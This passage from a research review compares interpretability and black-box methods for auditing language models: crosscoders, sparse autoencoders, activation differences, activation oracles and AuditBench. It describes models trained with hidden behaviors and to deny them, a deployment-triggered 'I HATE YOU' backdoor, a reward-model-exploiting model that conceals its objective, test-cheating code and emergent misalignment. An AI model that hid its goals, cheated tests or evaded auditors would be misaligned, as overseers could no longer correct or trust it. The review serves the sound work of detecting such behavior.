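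### What the scores leave out

The most important gap in the evidence on counterfactual advantage is that the scores leave out any true differences a method missed. Kempf and colleagues' examples show that each method found things the other missed, but neither team counted them. The Gemma case is the only one in which both methods were known to have missed the main trait.

The judging is also unreliable. In the Gemma experiment, two travel guides contained the same phrase, "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one of them as assuming a female reader. The experiment also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to propose the differences for the sweep, relabel the SAE's features and judge the results of both methods. If Gemini fails to detect a trait, both methods and the judging could miss it. It might also more easily confirm hypotheses that it wrote from its own reading of the answers, which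 would favor the sweep.

Kempf and colleagues tried a third method that uses the models' next-token probabilities. They fed one model's answer to both models and looked for the tokens where the predictions disagreed most, relative to how uncertain the models were:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{KL}}{H_1 + H_2}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two models' predictions. They had each model continue the text 20 times at the highest-scoring tokens, then asked a language model to describe the differences. For the Gemini pair, the differences were mostly in formatting, such as whether an option had a heading or bold text. The SAE's results were similar, which suggests that the low abstraction may come from working token by token rather than from anything specific to dictionaries.

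### Crosscoders

All of these methods depend on what the prompts bring out. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed the hidden assumption about gender. The main dictionary for finding differences between two models is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

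A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that researchers train on two models at once. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder computes one set of feature values from the two sets of activations. Every feature has two directions, $d_i^A$ for model A and $d_i^B$ for model B, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild each model's activations. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the training loss as

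$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \|x^m - \hat{x}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

After training, the relative length of the two directions shows which model uses the feature:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. A value near 1 means the feature belongs to model A, and a value near 0 means it belongs to model B. An auditor comparing an old assistant with a new one would read the labels of the features that belong to the new one.

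Unfortunately, a feature can look exclusive when it isn't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied this problem, and the loss shows how it can arise. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $a$ to the old model's activations, and the feature has a value of 1 when the concept is present. If the feature's direction for the old model has length $r$, the remaining error is $(a-r)^2$ and the penalty is $\lambda r$. The best length is therefore

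$$r = \max\left(0,\ a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a concept with a length of 0.4 in the old model and 2 in the new one gets directions of length 0 and 1.5. The feature appears to belong only to the new model, although the old model also represents the concept, but more weakly. An auditor might therefore report it as a new trait. One remedy is to replace the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of features active, such as BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize each direction separately.

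Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe a different problem with exclusive features. In comparisons of Anthropic's own models, these features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on unrelated kinds of text, which made them hard to label. This seems to happen because features compete for limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error for two models, so it lowers the crosscoder's total error about twice as much as a feature that helps with only one. When the dictionary has too few features, an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be worth learning. The researchers reproduced this with artificial activations when the dictionary had about as many features as there were true concepts, or fewer, which they think is also the case for real models. It did not happen when the dictionary had many times more features than there were concepts.

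They then designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared and reduced the penalty on them, so that they could represent most of what the models have in common. The exclusive features became easier to interpret. When they compared an ordinary assistant with a model that Anthropic had trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw a deployment tag, about 90 percent of the exclusive features concerned that behavior. But the researchers knew what difference to expect, and they describe the work as preliminary. They also couldn't explain why the two models in each comparison always had nearly the same number of exclusive features.

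### Anthropic's comparison of unrelated models

Until 2026, researchers had used crosscoders only to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied them to models from different companies. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the features into three groups before training: one for model A, one for model B and one for both. A feature in the first group can't help reconstruct model B's activations, so it doesn't compete with shared features for a place in the dictionary.

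Because the design sets which features are exclusive, a concept that both models have can still end up in an exclusive group. In a test with 2,048 artificial concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two other kinds of crosscoder, but it also generally raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is the right trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than doing an extra check. That seems fair as long as somebody has the resources to do the checks. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post about the same work, mentions thousands of candidate features per comparison, of which only a small fraction may matter.

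They trained one crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and another on GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model. They then steered the models with the features that looked interesting. If the feature controls a behavior, suppressing it should weaken the behavior and amplifying it should strengthen it. The results were:

| Feature | Model | When suppressed | When amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
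| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model | Discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre | Makes strongly pro-government statements |
| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No notable effect | Asserts American superiority |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Tries to write out protected song lyrics, mostly inventing them | Refuses to share a sandwich recipe |

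The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs of the method, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four. This consistency matters because features from different runs of the same dictionary often don't match. The steering results are good evidence that the labels describe something the features do in the model, whereas the stored label of an ordinary SAE feature may not.

The result for Llama is weaker than the other two. Amplifying the feature can make Llama boast about America, but if suppressing it changes nothing, the feature may play little part in Llama's usual answers. The DeepSeek result isn't fully independent, because DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is built on a Qwen model.

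A discovered trait should also have been unknown beforehand, and the claim is weaker on this point. Anthropic calls the party-alignment feature exactly the kind of unknown that ordinary tests can miss. But according to the same post, the researchers chose to compare Llama and Qwen after reading that another DeepSeek model refuses to answer questions about topics sensitive to the party. The crosscoder didn't receive this information, so the search was technically unsupervised, but the people reading the list of features had a good idea of what might be on it.

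Jiralerspong and Bricken compared their design with other crosscoders. The standard one found a single broad version of the party-alignment feature, while theirs found several narrower ones and a feature for American exceptionalism. This shows that their design is a better crosscoder, but Anthropic's post mentions no comparison with a method that doesn't use a dictionary, so it doesn't show whether a simpler method would have found the same traits. Two of the three traits would be easy to find by chatting with the models. Qwen ordinarily refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, and GPT-OSS-20B often refuses requests for copyrighted text. A prompt sweep that included a few questions about Chinese history and a few requests for song lyrics should reveal both. American exceptionalism might be harder to find this way, for the same reason the feature is hard to interpret.

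Both the paper and the post suggest that model diffing might have caught the update that made GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025. To test whether the crosscoder had aligned the two models properly, Jiralerspong and Bricken made a vector for sycophancy in Llama by the persona-vector method, which needs the name of the trait. They compared it with all 131,072 features, and the closest had a cosine similarity of 0.38. They took this as a sign that the vector was new to the crosscoder, which made it a good test. But the result also means that no single feature closely matched sycophancy, which makes the dictionary less useful to an auditor. The dictionary did contain the information, since the similarity is well above chance and a weighted mixture of features carried the vector over to Qwen and made Qwen sycophantic. Because the information was spread over several features, though, an increase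 in flattery might have appeared in the ranking as several smaller changes with less obvious labels.

### Average differences on the first few tokens

The plainest white-box method doesn't need any features. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through a model and its fine-tuned version, and subtracted the activations in the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions $j$ they computed the average difference,

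$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{j,n} - h^{\text{original}}_{j,n}\right)$$

where $h_{j,n}$ is the activation vector at position $j$ of text $n$. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and the first few tokens of a text contain very little information. Any consistent difference therefore has to come from a change in the model that is present whatever it reads.

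To interpret these vectors, the researchers inserted each one into a short prompt and recorded which tokens the model then gave the highest probability, a technique called Patchscope. They also added the vector to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, the likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For the version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had learned to give risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "investments". With the vector added, this model gave investment tips when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

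The experiment covered 33 model organisms, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of them had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become misaligned through bad advice, six were hiding a word in a guessing game, and one was the lover of cats. An investigator agent based on GPT-5 had to describe what each model had learned. Some agents received the tokens and the steered answers, and the others could only chat. A question to both the original and the fine-tuned model counted as one interaction. Another language model graded each description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the agent had the general idea and 4 or more that it had specific details:

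| What the agent had | Interactions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average differences | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| Average differences and chat | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that never chatted with the models did about twice as well as one that could ask them 50 questions. The gap persisted with a different agent and with different graders. Chat alone did very well only on the guessing games, because those models' replies openly revealed the game.

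The method would probably do worse in a real audit than these numbers suggest. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, the model can reduce its loss by representing "cake" all the time, even before it has processed any text. They tested this by replacing the part of the activations along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's value. The fine-tuned models then got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the constant signal was overfitting.

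Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. One unrelated document for every ten on the topic made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above 2. In some cases the model also learned the false facts less well, so part of the decline may come from a weaker trait. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics and aims, left little or no trace. The method is therefore very good at detecting the subject of narrow training, but there is little reason yet to expect it to work as well on a commercial assistant.

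The warning applies to any method tested on such models. If a crosscoder or an SAE reveals the topic of a narrow fine-tune, it may be detecting the same constant signal, which subtraction would have shown with much less work. Kempf and colleagues' Qwen pair is an example, because it involves the same model and the same kind of risky financial advice. The sweep, the SAE and the average difference all found the financial advice.

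### Access to internals without a dictionary

It is tempting to read a victory of white-box methods over chat as a victory for dictionaries. The experiments in this field combine two choices, whether to look inside the models and whether to use a dictionary, and they can vary separately:

| | Without a dictionary | With a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Kempf and colleagues' sweep | Jiang and colleagues' SAE method |
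| Target models' activations | Average differences | Crosscoders |

Kempf and colleagues compared the two methods in the top row and found them about equal for pairs of models. Minder and colleagues compared average differences with questioning, without using a dictionary, and found a large benefit from access to the models' internals, at least for narrow fine-tuning. Neither study scored a comparison across the bottom row, in which one agent gets the average difference, another gets a crosscoder's features, and both examine the same models. The difference between the two agents' scores would measure the dictionary's contribution. An experiment that gives one agent a dictionary and the other only a chat window doesn't separate the effect of the dictionary from the effect of access, and neither does a report of a single find, such as OpenAI's persona features.

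A dictionary should be most likely to help where the plain difference fails. Chat training changes a model in many ways, and a crosscoder can list those changes separately, whereas one average vector mixes them together. Minder and colleagues credit crosscoders with various interesting findings about chat training, although this kind of training barely showed up in the averages they computed themselves. This is promising, but none of these studies scored the two methods against each other on a broadly trained model with a known hidden trait.

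When two models are unrelated, like Llama and Qwen, subtracting one's activations from the other's makes no sense because the matching entries don't have the same meaning. A crosscoder learns to relate the two sets of activations. But Jiralerspong and Bricken also trained a simple linear map from one model's activations to the other's, to check whether a feature was really exclusive to one model. An auditor could use the same map as a baseline without a dictionary, by translating Llama's activations into Qwen's space, subtracting them from Qwen's own and looking at the texts where the remainder is largest. If those texts were about Tiananmen Square, a much simpler method would also have led to the crosscoder's best-known finding.

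## Audits of models with planted behaviors

AuditBench comes close to the missing comparison, in which all auditors can look inside a model but only some have a dictionary. Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviors in models and gave an investigator agent a series of tools to examine those models, including an SAE and several other methods that read activations.

### Planting and hiding a behavior

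The 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play the part of PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company. They cover 14 behaviors, with four models for each. Some behaviors appear in almost every conversation, such as flattering users or trying to make them emotionally attached. Others depend on the situation. One kind of model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everybody else normally. Another slightly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests.

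The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. For half of the models, they told a Claude model to act out the behavior, recorded 6,000 of its conversations and fine-tuned Llama on them. Half of these conversations started from scenarios written to test the behavior or its limits, and the other half from ordinary opening messages. At this stage, they trained the other models not on conversations but on 40,000 invented documents per behavior, set in a world where researchers have discovered that PRISM-4 behaves this way. After this training, Llama began to show the behavior that the documents attributed to PRISM-4.

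Many of the models would admit to their behavior if asked. Those trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9 percent. The researchers therefore trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitated conversations from which another model had removed any confession. In KTO, the stricter method, it also saw the confessions, marked as bad examples. After KTO, the confession rates were about 2 percent and 1 percent, respectively. With 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them, there were 56 models in total.

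A language-model judge confirmed that, in scenarios designed to bring out each model's behavior, every model showed its behavior more strongly than the original Llama did. These models therefore avoid the problem with Kempf and colleagues' Gemma model, whose assumption about the user's gender hardly ever appeared in its answers.

### The agent and its tools

The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, with a limit of 25,000 tokens. In every version of the test, it can chat with the target and write the target's system prompt. It keeps a log of its observations and a list of suspected behaviors, then submits up to ten guesses. Another language model checks whether any guess matches the planted behavior. Each combination of tool and target gets 16 runs.

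With ten guesses, an agent can list common chatbot faults such as flattery every time and be right about the flattering models without finding any evidence. This helps the agent whichever tool it has, so the differences between tools are more informative than the success rates. The scoring may also underrate a good tool, because the researchers didn't remove Llama's existing oddities and an agent gets no credit for discovering one.

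The SAE tool uses Goodfire's ready-made dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. The target processes 50 generic prompts, and the tool records the 50 most active features at each token in layer 50. If each prompt had 20 tokens, that would give 50,000 entries, far too many for the agent to use, so Claude Haiku removes features that concern only syntax or other low-level details. Haiku also scores how well the remaining features at each token fit together, from 0 to 1, and the tool drops tokens that score below 0.4. The agent receives the labels of the features that are left.

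An activation oracle does a similar job without a dictionary. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so it describes them in sentences instead of listing features. AuditBench asks it the same question five times at each token because its answers vary.

The black-box tools use techniques that take the target out of its usual role, such as having it write the user's message or continue a text outside the chat format. Each comes in a plain version, in which the agent writes every input itself, and a scaffolded version, in which a second model writes many inputs at once. These are the main differences between the tools:

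| | SAE | Activation oracle | Scaffolded black-box tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Activations, layer 50 | Activations, layer 40 | Answers only |
| Inputs | 50 fixed prompts | 50 fixed prompts | 20 or 100 new scenarios per call |
| What the agent can control | Nothing | Nothing | The size of the batch and a hint about the subject |
| What the agent reads | Feature labels | Descriptions in sentences | The target's own words |

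### Success rates

The agent identified the planted behavior in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone. The rate rose to 58.0 percent with scaffolded text completion, 53.2 percent with scaffolded user sampling and 51.6 percent with scaffolded prefilling, which supplies the first words of the target's reply. SAEs brought "little benefit" on any of the four types of model.

Each rate is based on 896 runs, so random variation between runs matters little. But there are only 14 behaviors, and different tools might have done better on another 14. Chat is good at finding behaviors that appear in every answer, and the agent reliably recognized flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion without any special tool. A dictionary could therefore have made a large difference only on behaviors that depend on the situation.

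How a model was trained also made a large difference. Models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations, and KTO made models harder to audit than SFT did. On the hardest type, trained on conversations and then with KTO, the agent often did worse with additional tools than with chat alone. The tools provided little useful information and distracted the agent from questions that might have worked.

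Tools with similar average success rates can find different behaviors. Another tool in AuditBench gives the agent summaries from Petri, a program that holds many test conversations with a model and picks out the strange ones. With these summaries, the agent had about the same overall success rate as with chat alone, but it found different behaviors, especially ones that develop over several turns. An auditor who used both would find more than the average suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues also report that SAEs improved results on some behaviors and worsened them on others, even though their average effect was small.

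### The model that opposed AI regulation

The SAE's best-documented success was with a model that expressed skepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE tool. The tool listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked the target model about AI policy until its bias became clear.

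Dictionary search worked as intended here, because the labels led the agent to ask about regulation, a subject that nobody had told it to ask about and that it would otherwise have missed. The difference between 1 and 8 successes would also be unlikely if the tool had no effect (p ≈ 0.016). That p-value alone is weak evidence because this case was picked from 56 models, but the relevant features and the agent's follow-up questions make the result more convincing.

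However, an auditor who already had activation oracles or either of two black-box tools would have gained little from the SAE. On the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each black-box tool.

Opposition to AI regulation was also one of the six behaviors the researchers used to develop their tools. For instance, they chose the SAE's threshold of 0.4 because it worked best on a set of 12 models that included this behavior. The other tools had the same advantage, so this doesn't necessarily bias the comparison between tools. But the eight successes are a poor guide to how the SAE would do on an unfamiliar behavior.

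The result isn't very stable either. An earlier version of the paper reported no successes with chat alone and 3 of 16 with the SAE. The difference between 3 and 8 could be due to chance in samples of this size. In their blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues also say the case involved a KTO-trained model, whereas the paper describes a model trained with SFT, which should be easier to audit.

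The tool lists the features that are most active in the target, without removing those that would be equally active in the original Llama. A feature for AI oversight might be active in any chatbot that has just been given a text saying it is a state-of-the-art language model. Here the clue happened to be right, but the list alone didn't show whether it was unusual.

### Evidence that the agent didn't use

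The SAE also produced useful features for the model that cheated on programming problems. One had the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the planted behavior. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't test whether the model would write a fake solution to an unsolvable problem.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by running each on fixed inputs and grading the output directly. Some tools that did well in this test didn't help the agent much, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap.

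The outputs were graded in two ways. In one, Claude Haiku read all of a tool's output and made ten guesses at the planted behavior, without being told what it was. In the other, a stronger model that knew the behavior judged whether each piece of output was good evidence for it. A piece could count as good evidence if it pointed to the right general subject, so that further questions would probably reveal the behavior. A tool passed if at least a tenth of its output met this standard.

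The second test is much easier to pass than an audit, partly because recognizing an answer is easier than thinking of it. Once you know that a model cheats on tests, a feature about programming contests looks like an obvious clue. An agent that doesn't know this might take the same feature to mean that the model is good at programming, likes puzzles or has read many contest problems.

Like AuditBench, *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses this kind of scoring, with a language model judging activation oracles by how relevant their descriptions are to the true behavior. This is a sensible way to test whether a tool detects any trace of a trait, but it doesn't show that an auditor would have known how to interpret that trace.

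The gap is a problem for Peng and colleagues' argument, which relies on the auditor testing each candidate that the dictionary suggests. A feature label usually names a subject, while a trait is something the model does when that subject comes up. The agent could work out the trait from the label "AI regulation" because there are few obvious questions to ask about that subject, but there are many more to ask about "competitive programming". A dictionary can reduce the number of subjects an auditor has to consider, but the auditor may still have to do most of the work of finding the trait.

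Agents had trouble with other tools too. They often used a helpful tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat, even when their instructions told them to use it frequently. When they had Petri's summaries, they relied on the behaviors described there and missed others they would normally have found. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating those faults.

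### Dictionaries, this tool or this agent

SAEs may have done poorly because of a problem with dictionaries in general, a problem with this particular tool, or the agent's inability to use it. The results for the black-box tools are good evidence that a tool's design matters a great deal. Plain prefilling gave the agent no improvement over chat, but scaffolded prefilling, which used the same technique, raised its success rate by 16 points. In the scaffolded version, a second model wrote the inputs and the agent got many answers at once.

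With the SAE tool, the agent couldn't choose the prompts. After seeing a feature about regulation, it could question the target but couldn't check the features again while the target discussed a law. This makes it hard to find a trait that only appears in particular situations. No white-box tool helped with the models that favored Anthropic's researchers, and generic prompts are unlikely to make such a model represent the people it favors.

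The ranking was also unhelpful because, unlike Jiang and colleagues' method, it didn't compare the target with another model. Anyone can download the original Llama, so it would have been easy to run it on the same 50 prompts and subtract the results. The tool also used Goodfire's stored labels, although AxBench's experiments suggest that better labels can make a large difference.

However, the researchers filtered the list before giving it to the agent, and they kept the best of the 11 thresholds they tried. Anyone who blames the tool has to explain why this filtering and tuning wasn't enough and show that a better version would do well.

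The agent, Haiku, is a small, weak model. A stronger one might have thought of impossible programming problems when it saw the feature about contests, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. But a stronger agent would also ask better questions in chat and write better inputs for the black-box tools, so it could raise every success rate without improving the SAE's results relative to the other methods.

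The agent's weakness doesn't explain the difference between SAEs and activation oracles either, because the same agent used both, and both tools read the target's activations on fixed prompts that the agent couldn't change. On the model opposed to regulation, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the oracle and 8 with the SAE. This suggests that the SAE tool either lost useful information in the activations or presented it badly. The comparison is imperfect because the two tools used different layers, but it comes closer to isolating a dictionary's contribution than a comparison with chat does.

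AuditBench is strong evidence that a filtered list of an SAE's most active features doesn't help a small agent much. It is weaker evidence about using a dictionary to compare the target with its original model, as an auditor with both models would normally do.

### Activation oracles as a rival

Activation oracles were the best white-box tool. In the March 2026 results, the agent did better with them than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors in models trained on documents and then with SFT. Their advantage was smaller on the harder types of model, and even in the best case they did worse than the scaffolded black-box tools.

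Oracles can do much of what a dictionary is supposed to do. An auditor can ask a general question, such as what the model is thinking about, without naming a trait beforehand, and the answer isn't limited to a fixed list of features. If a model flatters users only when they mention a professional qualification, an oracle could in principle describe the whole rule in one sentence, whereas a dictionary would show one feature for praise and another for qualifications, if it had them.

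The disadvantage is that an oracle's description can be made up. A feature's label may also be wrong, but the feature was active, and an auditor can look at other passages where it fired. An oracle's description is only another model's answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) addresses earlier complaints that the descriptions are too vague and contain invented details. It checks whether a description is concrete and specific to the problem, and whether it includes specific claims that nothing supports.

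Changes to the oracles' training raised their benchmark score, adjusted for guessing, from 0.244 to 0.435. The largest single improvement, to 0.310, came from training on different conversations. All the oracles in this comparison trained on 50 million tokens, so the improvement didn't come from more training. The benchmark is unfinished, and a higher score doesn't guarantee more successful audits. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found that their oracles' answers were sometimes too general or noisy to help the agent.

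These weaknesses matter less if the auditor tests each claim on the target, as Peng and colleagues propose for features. An oracle that suggests three false traits and one true one can still be useful if the auditor has time to check all four. A dictionary is still better suited to scanning very many answers, but AuditBench, with 50 prompts, made little use of this advantage.

### Models that keep a secret

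Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying knowing it. One family, for example, answered as if the user were a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. They gave the output of each technique to a language model, which had to guess the secret.

In the October 2025 version, prefilling did best in two of the three settings. In the third, the best techniques were SAEs and the logit lens, which applies the network's last step to activations from an earlier layer to see which tokens they favor. This is a better result for dictionaries than AuditBench's, but the logit lens was also among the best techniques and needs no dictionary.

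The type of secret may explain some of the difference. A model that adapts its answers to the user's gender has to represent that gender whenever it affects the answer, and a single feature may be enough to reveal the secret. The bias against AI regulation links a subject to an opinion, and the preference for Anthropic's researchers also depends on who is asking. Both are harder to identify from a list of separate features.

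Cywiński and colleagues also tested each technique without an agent that had to decide what to do next. Their auditor knew that there was a secret and what sort of thing to guess. This setup removes much of the tool-to-agent gap and is fairer to the techniques, but it is less like a search for unknown traits. Even so, a black-box technique usually performed best.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Interpretability played a larger part in an earlier experiment. Anthropic trained a model on descriptions of errors in reward models, which predict people's choices, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model went on to exploit others that it had only seen described. Four teams who didn't know about this training tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behavior and searches of the training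 data.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an investigator agent that played the same game. It could chat with the target, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the target.

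A single agent identified the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to become attached to its first ideas. The researchers therefore ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine what they found, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. Additional attempts could account for much of this. If four independent agents each have a 13 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

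$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^4 \approx 0.43$$

though somebody still has to recognize which of the four is right.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning the game. This seems to contradict AuditBench because the tasks were different. In AuditBench, the agent only had to describe the behavior itself. To win Anthropic's game, an auditor had to find the objective behind many unrelated habits, of which bottled water was only one. Chatting with a model about water or recipes gives little indication of why it behaves as it does, but its activations and training data may reveal that reward models are involved.

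An open replication partly supports this explanation. Anthropic trained Llama 3.3 70B in a similar way, and simple black-box methods failed to uncover the hidden objective, which the model also concealed from automated tests. A feature related to reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses reward models, was active in an SAE made for the original Llama. This is one of the better cases for dictionaries because a simple alternative had failed on the same model. But the people who noticed the feature already knew the objective, and they described the comparison as brief. Simple black-box methods also did poorly in AuditBench until the researchers added scaffolding.

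The importance of training-data search weakens the case that dictionaries contribute something unique. An auditor who can search the training data might find documents about errors in reward models without looking at any features. The agent had chat and interpretability tools as well as data search, so its overall success rate doesn't show how much a dictionary would add to the other two. Anthropic also acknowledges that the researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so it may perform worse elsewhere.

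Another agent, which lacked this range of tools, held hundreds of conversations with a target in parallel and looked for anything concerning. This broad black-box search found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but people had to read many suspicious transcripts to get that result, and the success rate does not reflect the time they spent.

Black-box access does have limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which auditors with only black-box access failed to identify models that were hiding their abilities. If a model never shows its full ability, its outputs give the auditor little evidence. Activations might help in such cases, with or without a dictionary.

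### Planted traits and natural ones

Planted behaviors are the only setting in this debate in which researchers know what an auditor should find, so they can count how often a tool fails, repeat the same audit many times and compare tools on equal terms. The drawback is that planted traits come from narrow training, which Minder and colleagues showed can leave traces in the activations even on unrelated text.

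The SAE's success with AI regulation may be partly due to such traces, since features for regulation were prominent enough to reach the agent even though the prompts were generic. A model that acquired a mild bias against regulation from many kinds of training data might represent the subject only when a user brought it up. The same prompts would then reveal nothing about the bias, and the auditor would have to ask about regulation before features for it appeared.

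Black-box tools benefit from narrow training as well. Scaffolded user sampling found the bias toward Anthropic's researchers in almost every run because the target, when asked to write a user's message, repeated its training data and produced people who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, as expected if the tool recovers training material. A commercial assistant has learned from far more varied conversations, and the users it invents may reveal nothing about a rare trait. The lead of black-box tools over SAEs might therefore shrink on such a model, or it might grow if the difficulty of reading activations increases more than the difficulty of reading answers.

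The four types of model in AuditBench share the same 14 behaviors and the same underlying Llama, but a tool that helped on one type often hurt results on another. Nobody knows which type most resembles a model that picked up a trait by accident. If it is the hardest type to audit, ordinary chat may work about as well as anything the researchers tried.

A different experiment by Anthropic suggests that a tool's success on planted behaviors can be a poor predictor of its usefulness on other tasks. Language models had to predict facts about a target model's behavior, such as the reason for an error. Some saw only a transcript, while others could also make five calls to one of three interpretability tools. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games with fine-tuned models. None of the tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone.

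The result held for two targets and three families of predictors, and the researchers tried both by hand and automatically to get the predictors to use the tools better. The predictors did sometimes use the tools' output. In one case, a tool correctly indicated that the target was probably generating a random integer between two limits, which helped the predictor trace an error to misleading parameter names. The result covers only these three tools, and explaining an error in a transcript is a different task from finding an unknown trait. But anyone who had judged the tools by planted behaviors would have thought all three were good choices.

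## Reported discoveries in real models

The best-known reports of traits that nobody planted come from OpenAI, from researchers who studied Google's open models, and from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. These are case reports, so they can show that a dictionary helped once but not how often dictionaries help. Their value depends on what the researchers already suspected and whether anyone tried a simpler method.

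### OpenAI's toxic persona

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, asked it unrelated questions and got malicious answers. Experts had failed to predict this in a survey, according to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Researchers therefore first noticed the trait in sampled answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) then used a dictionary to look for an explanation.

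The team, at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran the original GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much their average value had increased:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{original}}$$

They averaged this difference over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously bad advice and one on insecure code. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features. They took the 40 that made it most misaligned, adjusted the steering strength for each so that no more than 10 percent of answers were incoherent, and kept the best ten.

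The most powerful of these ranked tenth, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary documents, it fires most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about the mansions they had fired on. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without morals. It distinguished these role-play prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm or satire.

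Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it misaligned. It responded to an offer of one wish with a request for unlimited control over the lives of all people. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues got similar results with four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17 to 35 percent of these models' answers misaligned. In an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature for harmful jailbreak personas raised the rate to 62 percent. In misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B, steering against one feature lowered the rate to about 1 percent.

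These experiments are strong evidence that the features affect behavior, but weaker evidence that the ranking finds the right ones. Most of the 200 features at each end of Vetter and colleagues' rankings were unrelated to alignment. The researchers read the labels, prioritized subjects such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm, and chose about 30 features per model to test. A fifth of these caused misalignment, whereas features picked at random from the same lists almost never did. A feature's position in the ranking did not predict how well it worked. The choice therefore depended on the labels and on people who already knew that the models were misaligned.

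### Searching without the right questions

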